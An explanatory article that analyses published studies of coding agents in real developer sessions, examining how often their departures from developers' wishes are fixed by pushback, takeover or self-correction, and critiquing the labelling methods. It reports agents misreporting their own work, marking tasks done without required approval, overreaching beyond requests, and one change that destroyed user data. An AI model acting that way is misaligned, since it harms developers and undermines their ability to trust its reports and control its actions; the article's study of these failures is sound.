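# Who corrects coding agents in real sessions: resolution, self-correction and human correction rates

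## Coding sessions, misalignment and the logs that were studied

A coding agent, such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex, is an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project at a developer's request. Developers describe tasks in ordinary language, and the result is sometimes not what they wanted. In 2026 several groups of researchers began to count how often this happens in real work and who corrects it: the agent unprompted, the agent after the developer complains, or the developer. They used conversation logs that some developers publish alongside their code. The most cited count is in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

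### What happens between two messages

A session is one continuous logged exchange between a developer and a coding agent. It consists of turns, and a turn is either one developer message or all the work and the reply that the agent produces in response. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats. If a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again, all in one turn. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the turn ends when the model judges that it has finished or that it needs more context. The developer then has to check whether the work is actually finished.

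Editing is a fairly small part of what coding agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions, contains almost 2 million tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a command) and some 229,000 developer messages, or roughly nine actions per message. More than 45% of the actions were terminal commands, 14.7% were file reads and 14.0% were edits. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted 55 minutes or more.

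A developer can stop or correct the agent before its turn ends. In Claude Code, pressing the escape key stops the agent at once, and a correction typed while it works reaches it as soon as the current actions finish. A setting determines how much the developer sees before the agent acts. In manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and terminal command. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions instead of the developer and blocks the risky ones.

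The studies distinguish between IDE and CLI agents. An IDE (integrated development environment) is the editor in which developers write code, and an IDE agent works in a chat panel beside the open files. A CLI (command-line interface) agent runs in a text terminal. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much the same team, treats these as different ways of working: IDE developers go back and forth with the agent turn by turn, while CLI developers hand over a larger task and let the agent plan and carry out the steps. The boundary is blurry, since Claude Code also runs inside editors and Anthropic describes the underlying loop as identical everywhere. The two groups of sessions also differ in which agents developers used and for what, so Tang and colleagues caution against attributing any difference between them to the interface.

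### Three ways to put an error right

In an invented example, a developer with a small online shop asks an agent to add a discount field below the postcode on the checkout page, to accept percentages with two decimals, and to leave all other files alone. The agent reads the checkout code, makes its edits, runs the tests and reports that the field works. But the code rounds discounts to whole percentages, the field sits above the postcode, and the agent has renamed a settings file.

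The developer has noticed none of this and asks for a test of the new field. While writing the test, the agent notices the rounding, mentions it and fixes it. This is **self-correction**, where the agent fixes its own departure without the developer having objected. The developer then opens the page and writes that the field is in the wrong place, and the agent moves it. This is a **correction after pushback**. Pushback is a developer message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the agent's work, though each study defines it slightly differently. Finally, the developer spots the renamed file and writes, "I've changed the name back myself, leave it." This is a **developer takeover**, where the developer supplies the fix or does the work instead of the agent. Pasting the correct code into the chat would also count.

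Two labelling rules affect every result based on the labels. Tang and colleagues define self-correction as a fix on a later turn. As written, this excludes a failed test followed by a second edit within the same turn. They also require a visible resolution, meaning a clear sign in the logged conversation that the problem was fixed. If the developer had closed the session right after complaining about the misplaced field, Tang and colleagues would have labelled the outcome "unknown", even if the developer had moved the field by hand a minute later. If the developer had restored the file name without commenting, there would have been nothing to label.

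Pushback in real sessions can be very terse. In one episode that Tang and colleagues reproduce, a developer asked the agent in Japanese to put the latest code into production. The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's terminal did not accept. The developer replied with just the resulting error, and the agent said it would run the commands separately. This counts as a correction after pushback, although the developer never said that the agent had done anything wrong. It is the only one of the seven episodes in the paper's appendix of examples with a visible resolution.

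### What "misalignment" means here

AI safety researchers use "misalignment" for a much larger problem. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, traces the concern to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. The problems it describes include systems that learn a different goal from the one specified, systems that satisfy the letter of their objective through a loophole (specification gaming), and the possibility that advanced systems will seek power over people. An AI that is misaligned in this sense pursues the wrong goals, but a coding agent that puts a form field in the wrong place may simply have misread a sentence.

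The coding studies take their narrower sense of alignment from a list in the same review. The list, which draws on Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), names six things an AI might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values. An agent aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do, while an agent aligned with intentions does what the person means. King Midas, whose wish was granted literally, is the standard example of the gap between the two. Shen and colleagues choose values as the goal of alignment. Tang and colleagues keep only instructions and intentions, because chat logs cannot reliably provide the evidence needed to judge the other four.

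The logs include both kinds of failure. Some agents broke a plain instruction, for instance by marking tasks as done without the explicit approval the developer required. Intentions are less clear-cut than instructions. One developer asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent said yes and built infinite scrolling, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

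Tang and colleagues count a departure as misalignment only if the developer visibly corrects it or objects to it in the conversation. If an agent rewrites three files that nobody mentioned and the developer likes the result or never notices, that is not misalignment by this definition. They record each case as an episode, which quotations from the session must support. Some episodes are serious. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent made a change to a cloud configuration that, by the developer's account, destroyed existing user data. The agent's next round of changes would have deleted the user accounts again.

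### The SpecStory exports

The larger of the two collections behind these figures comes from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents. SpecStory's *Install our extensions* describes an add-on for two editors, Cursor and VS Code with GitHub Copilot, and a separate program for terminal agents. The editor add-on saves prompts, responses and blocks of code as text files in a folder inside the project, and does so by default, according to SpecStory's *Save and reuse conversations*. The files stay on the developer's machine until the developer commits them to the project's version history and uploads them. If the project is a public repository on GitHub, anyone can then read the conversations.

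*Programming by Chat* found the logs by searching GitHub for SpecStory's folder name. Because GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, the study ran a separate search for each date, using the date at the start of each file name. Tang and colleagues repeated the search on April 30, 2026, and found 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 2,588 came from CLI agents.

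The best description of the projects covers only the 11,579 IDE sessions from the earlier search, in March 2026. These were mostly small, recent, personal projects. Of the repositories, 67.3% had a single contributor. The median project had 15 commits over four active days, and nine in ten dated from 2025 or later. English accounted for 59.7% of developer messages, Chinese for 18.5% and Japanese for 8.3%. The team also removed 3,512 duplicate files, 58% of them from one developer who kept backups of the same chats.

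A SpecStory file records the conversation between developer and agent more fully than the work they do. Many agent platforms display file edits and command output outside the chat, so the log may include the agent's statement that it updated a file but no record of the update. The log also usually omits the contents of project documents that the developer refers to by name, and it does not include code the developer typed by hand. It does not identify the language model behind the agent, and early exports do not identify the agent either.

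### The SWE-chat records

The second collection is SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues assembled from the session logs of developers who had chosen to turn on a logging tool called Entire. According to Entire, a developer installs the program, enables it in a repository, works with a supported agent, then commits and pushes (uploads) the code. Pushing also uploads the session log to a separate branch of the repository.

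These records contain more than the SpecStory files. According to Entire's *Core concepts*, they include the transcript, timestamps, the type of agent, counts of the text processed, and an estimate of how many lines the agent and the human each contributed. Because the transcripts include the agent's tool calls, Baumann and colleagues could replay every edit in order and compare the result with the code the developer finally committed. They could not have done this with a saved chat alone.

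The logs also have gaps. Entire stores the paths of the files that a session touched but not their contents, and it strips out passwords and similar secrets before saving. Baumann and colleagues do not collect images, so any screenshot that came with a complaint is missing. The most awkward gap is that Entire makes a permanent record only when somebody commits. If a developer gives up on the agent's output and commits nothing, the session is not recorded, and Baumann and colleagues accept that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

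Tang and colleagues used 5,785 SWE-chat sessions from 198 repositories, logged between January and April 2026. By its September 2026 release, SWE-chat had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. The share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in the September one, so anyone quoting a SWE-chat figure needs to say which release it comes from.

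### The combined set

Tang and colleagues matched repository names and found no overlap between the two collections. Together they make 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories.

| Setting | Agent | Sessions | Median developer messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDE | Cursor | 3,234 | 3 |
| IDE | GitHub Copilot | 366 | 3 |
| IDE | Unknown | 8,631 | 3 |
| CLI | Claude Code | 6,648 | 5 |
| CLI | Codex | 517 | 1 |
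| CLI | OpenCode | 624 | 8 |
| CLI | Gemini CLI | 39 | 2 |
| CLI | Cursor CLI | 32 | 3 |
| CLI | Unknown | 483 | 3 |

The rows add up to 12,231 IDE and 8,343 CLI sessions, but the counts in the paper's text imply 12,201 and 8,373. The 30-session difference is too small to affect any result, but someone recomputing a rate will encounter it.

The agent is unknown for 44% of the sessions and is Claude Code for another 32%. Within the SWE-chat portion, Anthropic's Claude models produced 94.9% of the labelled responses, so Tang and colleagues do not compare models. All the IDE sessions come from SpecStory and about 69% of the CLI sessions from SWE-chat, so comparing the two settings partly means comparing two logging tools. When Tang and colleagues repeated their main IDE–CLI comparisons within SpecStory alone, the differences had the same direction, though some were smaller.

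Session length matters when interpreting resolution rates. The median IDE session has three developer messages, and the median CLI session has five. A request, an objection and a confirmation that the fix worked would take three messages. At least half of the Codex sessions have only one developer message, so they cannot contain an episode because the developer sends no later message in which to object.

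Tang and colleagues used a language model to find and label episodes of misalignment in the 20,574 sessions. They recorded 16,118 episodes, of which 1,504 (9.33%) had a visible resolution. Of these resolutions, 91.49% were corrections after pushback, 5.52% were developer takeovers and 2.99% were self-corrections.

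## Labelling how each episode ended and counting the results

Tang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, label each of the 16,118 episodes using a written codebook. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It labelled each episode on four axes: what the agent did wrong, why, how the mistake affected the developer, and how the episode ended. The figures on who corrects coding agents all come from the last axis.

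### The codebook

The judge first labels each episode "resolved" or "unknown". "Resolved" requires one of three explicit signals: the agent corrects its work, the developer confirms the fix, or later events show that it worked. Otherwise, the judge defaults to "unknown". There is no label for an episode that clearly stayed broken, so the judge has to choose "unknown" even if the developer writes "still wrong, I give up".

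For resolved episodes only, the judge then picks one of three resolvers: self-correction, correction after pushback or developer takeover. The number of attempts doesn't matter, so a fix on the first try gets the same label as a fix after six complaints. The codebook also has no rule for mixed endings. If the agent repairs half the damage after a complaint and the developer repairs the rest, the judge has to pick one resolver.

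A reply can count as pushback without containing a complaint or an instruction. In the production deployment described earlier, the developer replied only with an error message from PowerShell, a command-line program for Windows, about the two commands that the agent had joined.

Calling that pushback is a defensible reading of the rule, since the developer did point out the problem, but it makes the label depend on who passed on the error. If the agent had run the command itself, seen the same message and split the command on a later turn, the episode would have met the definition of self-correction. The "after pushback" class therefore includes episodes where the developer only forwarded an error message, as well as those where the developer noticed the mistake.

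The example counts as resolved even though the last message quoted is the agent's statement that it will run the commands separately, and none of the quotations show the commands succeeding or the code reaching production. The codebook allows this because it treats a correction by the agent as a signal of resolution. But Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of all episodes, so there is some reason to doubt a resolution based on the agent's word.

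The body of the paper and its codebook define takeover differently. In the body, developers take over when they explicitly say they are reverting, patching or completing the work themselves. The codebook also includes developers who supply the correct code, answer or "redirect" within the conversation. A developer who pastes in a working function therefore meets the codebook's definition but not necessarily the one in the body. "Redirect" is the most awkward word, because much ordinary pushback also redirects the agent. For example, "no, above the postcode" is both an objection and a redirect.

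The judge used the codebook's broader definition of takeover, so the published rate of 5.52% does not measure the share of problems that developers fixed by hand. Tang and colleagues also think the rate is probably an underestimate, because many takeovers happen outside the logged conversation. The class can therefore include some ordinary objections and still miss many real takeovers.

### From percentages to counts

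The table converts the paper's published percentages into whole numbers of episodes, calculated from the figures it reports. The small classes look rather different as counts.

| How the episode ended | Episodes | Share of visible resolutions | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected after pushback | 1,376 | 91.49% | 8.5% |
| Developer takeover | 83 | 5.52% | 0.5% |
| Self-corrected | 45 | 2.99% | 0.3% |
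| All visible resolutions | 1,504 | 100% | 9.33% |
| Unknown | 14,614 | n/a | 90.67% |

Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% followed pushback. This does not mean that 91% of all misalignments needed developer correction. Across all episodes, 8.5% have a recorded fix after pushback. A developer objected or corrected the agent in 100% of episodes, because an episode enters the data only when that happens.

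Some later papers report the result as a share of visible resolutions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which compares agents' plans and reports with logs of their actions, cites it as "most visible resolutions required explicit user correction". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the exact percentage and treats the figures as describing the visible burden of recovery in this collection of sessions, not among all users of agents.

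A July 2026 post on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog drops the qualifier partway through. Its results section reports the 91.49% correctly and notes that only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, but its list of takeaways calls the 91.49% a share of "resolutions". The post also says the remaining episodes "were unresolved or the session ended", which the labels cannot show. It applies the 2.99% self-correction rate specifically to inaccurate self-reporting, although the figure covers resolved episodes of every kind.

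The label records only that the fix came after the objection. It doesn't show whether the agent would have found the problem by itself on the next turn. Even careful summaries of the result tend to go further and say that the resolutions "required" correction, as the paper's abstract does.

### IDE and CLI sessions

Tang and colleagues also publish these percentages for each of the two settings. The counts below reproduce all of them and add up to the totals above. The percentages for the three resolvers are shares of the visible resolutions in each setting.

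| | IDE | CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes (approximate) | 10,440 | 5,680 |
| With a visible resolution | 875 (8.38%) | 629 (11.08%) |
| Corrected after pushback | 790 (90.29%) | 586 (93.16%) |
| Developer takeover | 64 (7.31%) | 19 (3.02%) |
| Self-corrected | 21 (2.40%) | 24 (3.82%) |

Pushback is much more common than takeover in both settings. The takeover rate is more than twice as high in IDE sessions. If the episodes were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.0003 in a two-proportion test). One plausible reason is that IDE developers already have the code open and can undo or edit it in a few seconds. This is hard to confirm because takeover also includes cases where developers typed the right answer into the chat.

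The self-correction rates, however, can't be reliably told apart. Terminal agents' rate is 60% higher than editor agents', but the comparison is based on 21 episodes against 24, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.11.

CLI sessions also have a higher overall rate of visible resolution. This doesn't necessarily mean that CLI agents fix more of their mistakes, because CLI sessions contain more developer messages, so there are more chances for a fix or a confirmation to appear in the log.

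### Self-correction of operational errors

Tang and colleagues report a much higher self-correction rate, 20.21%, for operational execution errors such as malformed commands and wrong paths. The counts rule out the literal reading, that a fifth of all such episodes ended in self-correction. Operational errors make up 2.87% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 463. A fifth of those would be roughly 94 self-corrections, more than twice the 45 in the whole dataset.

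The percentage must therefore refer to resolved episodes only. If 94 operational errors had a visible resolution and agents self-corrected 19 of them, the rate would be 20.21%. (The appearance of 94 in both calculations is a coincidence.) Two other pairs also fit, 38 of 188 and 39 of 193, but they would leave only six or seven self-corrections for all other kinds of failure combined. The replication package can only partly settle this, because Tang and colleagues released only episodes from repositories whose licences permit redistribution.

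The takeover rate for overreach, where the agent does more than the developer asked, must also be a share of resolved episodes. Tang and colleagues give this rate as 13.33%. Overreach accounts for about 1,644 episodes, and 13.33% of those would be about 219 takeovers, but the whole dataset has only 83.

If 19 of 94 is right, operational errors account for 42% of all self-corrections but less than 3% of the episodes, and the self-correction rate among the other resolved episodes is 26 in 1,410, or 1.8%. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher rate for operational errors to feedback from the shell and other tools, which often exposes these errors immediately. That seems right. The PowerShell episode was also an operational error that the shell exposed immediately, but the developer passed the message to the agent, so the judge counted it as pushback.

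The 2.99% average therefore combines a small group of errors that a computer reports with a much larger group that a person usually has to notice, such as a misplaced field on a web page, which produces no error message.

### How precise the self-correction rate is

The self-correction rate is based on only 45 cases, so it is subject to some chance variation. If the 1,504 visible resolutions were a random sample from a larger population of similar ones, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 2.2% to 4.0%, or 34 to 60 self-corrections in a sample of this size. This interval uses the Wilson method, which suits small proportions.

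The true interval is probably wider because the episodes are clustered. Several can come from one session, and many from one developer working in one repository. Tang and colleagues found that if a session contained any misalignment, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing some, compared with 33.6% otherwise. If clustering reduced the information in the 1,504 episodes to that of 752 independent ones, the interval would run from 2.0% to 4.5%.

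Labelling errors are a bigger problem. Tang and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human experts' labels, and the two matched 96% of the time on whether an episode was resolved. That is better than guessing, but by less than it sounds, because about 91% of episodes are "unknown". Labelling every episode "unknown" would score about 91% on a sample with the same mix.

The remaining 4% error rate amounts to about 645 episodes. If these errors all overcounted or all undercounted visible resolutions, the true rate could be as low as 5.3% or as high as 13.3%, instead of the published 9.33%. In practice, the two kinds of error would partly cancel out.

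The evidence is weaker for the judge's labels of who resolved the episode. In the revised paper, the judge agreed with the experts on 30 of just 34 resolved cases (88%), which gives a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 73% to 95%. The first version had reported 79% on 14 cases. If the 34 cases had the same mix as the full dataset, only one of them would be a self-correction, so the test barely measures how well the judge recognises self-corrections, the class that matters most here. With that mix, a judge that answered "after pushback" every time would again score about 91%, slightly higher than the real one did.

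A small error rate among the 1,376 episodes labelled "after pushback" can distort the count of 45 self-corrections. If 2% of those episodes, about 28, were really self-corrections, the self-correction count would rise from 45 to 73 and the rate from 2.99% to 4.9%. If instead 28 of the 45 episodes labelled as self-corrections were really fixed after pushback, only 17 would remain and the rate would be 1.1%. A 2% error rate is also optimistic, because at the accuracy measured on the 34 cases, about 177 of the 1,504 resolver labels would be wrong, nearly four times the number of episodes labelled as self-corrections.

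The main finding, that most visible resolutions followed pushback, still holds. Even if all of those 177 errors were episodes wrongly labelled "after pushback", that class would still hold about 80% of the visible resolutions. The share that agents self-corrected, 2.99%, is an estimate and is only precise enough to report as "about 3%".

Tang and colleagues ran several checks on the labels, which mostly support the large class rather than the small one. They repeated the whole process on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which extracted 362 valid episodes where GPT-5.4 had extracted 340. The split between resolvers was similar. But at the published rates, 340 episodes would contain about 32 visible resolutions and only one self-correction, so the similar split cannot confirm the 2.99% figure for self-correction.

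The two models differed on how many episodes had any visible resolution, and GPT-5.4 found fewer. The 9.33% figure therefore depends partly on which model judged the episodes. Another model given the same codebook would probably have found more resolutions in the same sessions.

In another check, Tang and colleagues kept only the episodes that the extracting model had marked as high-confidence, 93.88% of the total. Every category in their results moved by less than one percentage point. A shift of just under one point would matter little for a class at 91%, but it would change a class at 2.99% by almost a third.

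### What "unknown" covers

In the codebook, "unknown" means only that the judge found no clear sign of a fix, so the 90.67% can't be read as the share of problems that nobody fixed. The label covers cases where the developer got what they wanted and moved on to the next request, cases where the developer fixed the code by hand, sessions that ended too early to tell, and problems that remained unfixed.

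Developers have little reason to say when a fix works, since they can just carry on, but they have to come back and report one that fails. Tang and colleagues make this point, citing their earlier study *Programming by Chat*, and warn that the figures describe what is observable within a session, not true resolution rates.

The judge may also have labelled some episodes unknown because of what it was given to read. According to its published instructions, it received a record of each episode, with a name, a short description and supporting quotations. A language model had written those records in an earlier pass. Tang and colleagues told that model to cover the developer's intention, the agent's departure from it, the developer's objection and the resulting harm, but did not ask it to record whether the problem was later fixed. Elsewhere in the revised paper, they refer to the judge's reading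 of "the session", so it may have seen more than the records. If it had only the records, it would have missed any fix that came after the last quotation.

The paper's examples suggest that this matters. Six of the seven are labelled "unknown", and in four of those six, the quotations end with the developer's objection or a pasted error message and omit the agent's next reply, where a fix would normally appear. In one, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape, and the agent took this as a complaint and changed the format. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. According to the description, the agent's change "had to be undone", but the quotations don't show whether anyone undid it, or who.

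In the episode where the agent's cloud configuration change destroyed user data, the developer reverted code and had to recover the system's state manually, according to the description. That sounds a lot like a takeover. But the developer may never have got the lost data back, so it is hard to call the problem fixed, and the judge labelled the ending "unknown". Takeovers after serious damage may be especially likely to get this label.

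### Bounds on the self-correction rate

Since the unknown group is so large, the self-correction rate across all episodes depends almost entirely on what happened inside it. If *a* is the proportion of unknown episodes that really ended in self-correction, the overall share is

(45 + 14,614 × *a*) / 16,118.

With *a* at zero, the share is 0.3%. With *a* at one, it is about 91%. The resemblance to the headline 91.49% is accidental and could cause further confusion, since this 91% is the highest conceivable share of self-correction and the headline figure is a share of fixes after pushback. The same calculation for all three resolvers gives these limits:

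| Share of all episodes | If no unknown episode ended this way | If every unknown episode did |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected after pushback | 8.5% | 99.2% |
| Developer takeover | 0.5% | 91.2% |
| Self-corrected | 0.3% | 90.9% |

The extremes are implausible, but they show how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions. Saying that agents self-corrected 2.99% of all the problems that were eventually fixed assumes that the hidden fixes had the same mix of resolvers as the visible ones, which is doubtful. A fix after pushback has a good chance of leaving a trace in the chat because the developer is already discussing the problem with the agent, but a developer who repairs the code by hand leaves a trace only by mentioning it. Takeovers are therefore probably underrepresented among the visible fixes, which probably makes the share of pushback too high.

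Small changes in the assumption have large effects. If one in ten unknown episodes had ended in self-correction, the overall self-correction share would be 9.3%, higher than the share with a recorded fix after pushback. The logs neither confirm that figure nor rule it out. The upper limit is much less believable than it looks from the arithmetic alone, because the data include only episodes in which a developer objected, and a fix that follows an objection to the same problem is not a self-correction.

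## Why corrections made before a complaint are not counted

The 2.99% self-correction rate leaves out corrections an agent makes before it replies, when it has the best chance to correct itself. Suppose an agent edits the checkout code, runs the tests, sees two failures, fixes the cause, reruns the tests and reports that the work is done. The developer receives working code and has nothing to object to. Tang and colleagues record an episode only when there is an objection, so their figures don't include the repair.

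The rounding error in the shop example, which the agent fixed on a later turn, would also not be counted, because the developer never objected to it. An episode requires an objection, so it can't include a self-correction, which by definition happens without one.

### The extraction and filtering rules

Tang and colleagues built the dataset in two passes. In the first, GPT-5.4 read each session and wrote up candidate episodes. They instructed it to record only problems that drew pushback from the developer and materially impeded the developer's progress, and to prefer a short, well-supported list over a complete one. An error that the agent fixed before replying draws no pushback and usually doesn't materially impede progress, so it doesn't qualify.

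The instructions also exclude failures in work that the agent decided to do on its own, such as exploring the codebase or refactoring code that nobody mentioned. Agents often do such work. If an agent looks for the checkout code in the wrong folder, sees that the folder is empty and tries another, neither the error nor the correction counts. Read literally, the exclusion would also remove every case of overreach, but the dataset contains many. The codebook requires visible pushback for overreach, so in practice unrequested work seems to count only if the developer complains about it.

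In the second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each candidate and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Three of its eight standard reasons for rejection apply when the developer did not object: a claim about the developer's intention without a correction (19.60% of rejections), an unrequested action without a complaint (14.97%) and a criticism of the agent's working style that the developer never made (4.25%). Together they account for about 5,350 rejected candidates. Many of these may not have been problems at all, and Tang and colleagues do not report how many the agent went on to fix.

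Shortening the logs causes a smaller loss. Before the first pass, Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns and kept equal amounts of the beginning and end. The limit ranged from 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions to 500 in very long ones. Five hundred characters is about 80 words, enough for the agent's opening remark and the last lines of its report, but a failed test and its repair would usually be in the part that was cut.

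To check the effect of the cuts, they repeated the extraction on 30 sessions without any cuts. Of the episodes found in either version, 81.8% appeared in both. They conclude that the cuts rarely add or remove episodes, but this slightly understates the difference, since nearly one in five episodes appeared in only one version. Still, restoring the missing text would probably not add many self-corrections, because the model still could not record anything without an objection.

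### Two agents with the same published rate

In an invented example, agents A and B each depart from what developers wanted 1,000 times. Agent A fixes 900 of these departures before replying, and agent B fixes none. Developers object to 80% of the remaining departures, and 10% of the resulting episodes have a visible resolution. For both agents, the resolutions split among self-correction, correction after pushback and takeover in the published proportions.

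| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed before replying | 900 | 0 |
| Remaining when the agent replies | 100 | 1,000 |
| Episodes (80% draw pushback) | 80 | 800 |
| Visible resolutions (10%) | 8 | 80 |
| Expected self-corrections among them (2.99%) | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Published self-correction rate | 2.99% | 2.99% |
| Self-corrected share of all departures, before replying or visibly later | 90.0% | 0.2% |

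The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *e* be the share of departures that the agent fixes before replying, and *s* the share of visible resolutions that are self-corrections. The published rate is

[1,000 × (1 − *e*) × 0.8 × 0.1 × *s*] / [1,000 × (1 − *e*) × 0.8 × 0.1] = *s*.

The term (1 − *e*) cancels, so the published rate is the same for any agent that leaves at least some departures unfixed.

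The two agents differ in their number of episodes, 80 against 800. So if agents became better at checking their work, there would be fewer episodes per developer message. Tang and colleagues found that this rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026. But it would also fall if agents made fewer errors or developers checked less carefully, so the trend alone doesn't show whether self-correction improved.

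The example assumes that the remaining problems end the same way for both agents. In real sessions, an agent that checks its work more thoroughly could have a *lower* published rate, because agents self-correct operational errors much more often than other kinds. If they had caught every operational error before replying, the published rate would cover only the other resolved episodes and would probably fall from 2.99% to about 1.8%.

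### What the 45 self-corrected episodes may be

The judge found 45 self-corrected episodes, but there should be none if every episode requires an objection and a self-correction requires the absence of one. None of the seven examples in the paper's appendix is self-corrected, so the rules are the only basis for inferring what these episodes are like.

Some may come from a difference in wording. Any correction or pushback counts under the extraction rule, but only explicit pushback rules out the self-correction label under the codebook. A question like "is the server supposed to be down?" might therefore count as pushback under the first but not the second. Others may come from objections made after the fix. If an agent deletes a file and restores it on its next turn, and the developer then complains, the model can record the episode because its instructions say to include resolved problems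 that caused meaningful friction.

The rule that every episode contains an objection may also have a few exceptions, because of a gap in the filter. The filter's instructions require visible pushback for claims about intentions, unrequested actions and working style. For claims that the agent broke an explicit instruction, they count pushback as strong support but don't clearly require it. Suppose a developer tells the agent to run the tests before every commit, and the agent forgets, admits this on its next turn and runs them. The quotations alone would prove that the agent broke the instruction, so the record might pass without any complaint.

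Labeling errors could account for all 45 self-corrections. Two reviewers checked 200 of the accepted records and judged 93% to be genuine misalignment. If the remaining 7% is typical of all 16,118 episodes, about 1,130 don't belong in the data, 25 times the number of self-corrections. The judge may also have misidentified who resolved some episodes.

The replication package includes the labels for every episode, so anyone can list the self-corrected episodes and read those from repositories with permissive licences. These episodes got into the data through ambiguities, exceptions or mistakes, so there is little reason to treat them as a fair sample of how agents correct themselves.

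### How often agents fix errors during a run

Measuring corrections made before the reply requires a trajectory, the step-by-step record of an agent's actions and their results. Researchers can search it for errors and repairs whether or not anyone complained. Most trajectory studies use benchmarks, in which an agent works alone on a set task and tests determine whether it succeeded.

The two trajectory studies that Tang and colleagues cite as related work report no recovery rate. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 bug-fixing tasks. They recorded which edits caused syntax errors and which tests failed. This is much of the data needed to calculate a recovery rate, but they used it to explain success. Agents that spent more of their steps on checking tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation 0.50), although one agent solved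 about 78% of the tasks with almost no checking.

The length of a run is not a reliable sign of failed self-correction, because extra steps can be useful repairs or wasted ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three agents on similar tasks and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones. In one case, two of the agents misidentified the cause of an algebra bug and kept adding code to handle errors their own fixes had caused. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were 10% longer.

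*LH-Bench* (2026) gives a direct rate of self-correction for agents that turned screen designs into working web pages. They worked autonomously, with a written expert workflow to follow. Across 96 runs, a language model identified 590 errors in the transcripts and judged that the agents had fixed 415 of them, or 70.3%. The rate was 74.0% for Codex with GPT-5.2, 71.1% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 63.6% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

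Whether an error was fixed depended more on its type than on the agent. Agents fixed 47 of 51 syntax, type and build errors, for which a compiler or similar tool usually reports what went wrong. They fixed 278 of 419 failed tool calls, such as timeouts and missing files, but only one of six configuration errors.

The 70% and 3% self-correction rates have different denominators and mostly concern different errors. The errors in *LH-Bench* are largely technical failures that a tool can report. In the developers' sessions, the largest categories were violated constraints (38.33% of episodes) and misread requests (26.95%), and a program can violate a constraint or do the wrong thing without producing an error message. The 70.3% is evidence that agents correct many errors before they reply, but it can't be applied to the departures that developers complain about.

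Recovery is also common in terminal work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using seven models (including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5) in three agent programs. A language model drafted the labels and two people reviewed them. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. This figure is a share of successful runs, so it doesn't give a recovery rate per error or cover errors in the failed runs.

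In the same study, error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents outside coding and found that they recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%). The rate was 55% in desktop and browser tasks, with agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and 33% in a separate set of web tasks with GPT-5. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers reviewed every annotation. They judged each error against the task's goal and counted it as recovered when the observed state showed that the agent had removed the problem. Of the 725 recoveries, 172 had no identifiable point at which the agent recognised its mistake.

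### Errors that survive the first reply

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match to the codebook's idea of self-correction, a fix on a later turn without an objection. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked on 73 programming tasks of two to ten stages each. An agent built the first version of a feature and then extended it in one continuous session. Hidden tests checked the code after every stage, but the agent never learned the results. It just received the next request, as it would from a developer who had not noticed anything wrong.

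In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The figure was 95.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so newer models have this weakness too. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34, or roughly 3.5% of the approximately 980 stages implied by these figures.

The 3.5% is a share of all stages that followed a failure, and the 2.99% is a share of the complaints that ended in a visible fix, so their closeness is a coincidence. The hidden tests were also probably stricter than many developers would be.

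Wang and colleagues tested the code only at the end of each stage, so they too missed anything that an agent broke and fixed within a stage. Together with the rates for single runs, their result suggests that agents fix many of the errors discovered while they are working, but rarely return to one after declaring the work finished. This is an inference, not a measured drop from 70% to 3.5%, because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of error.

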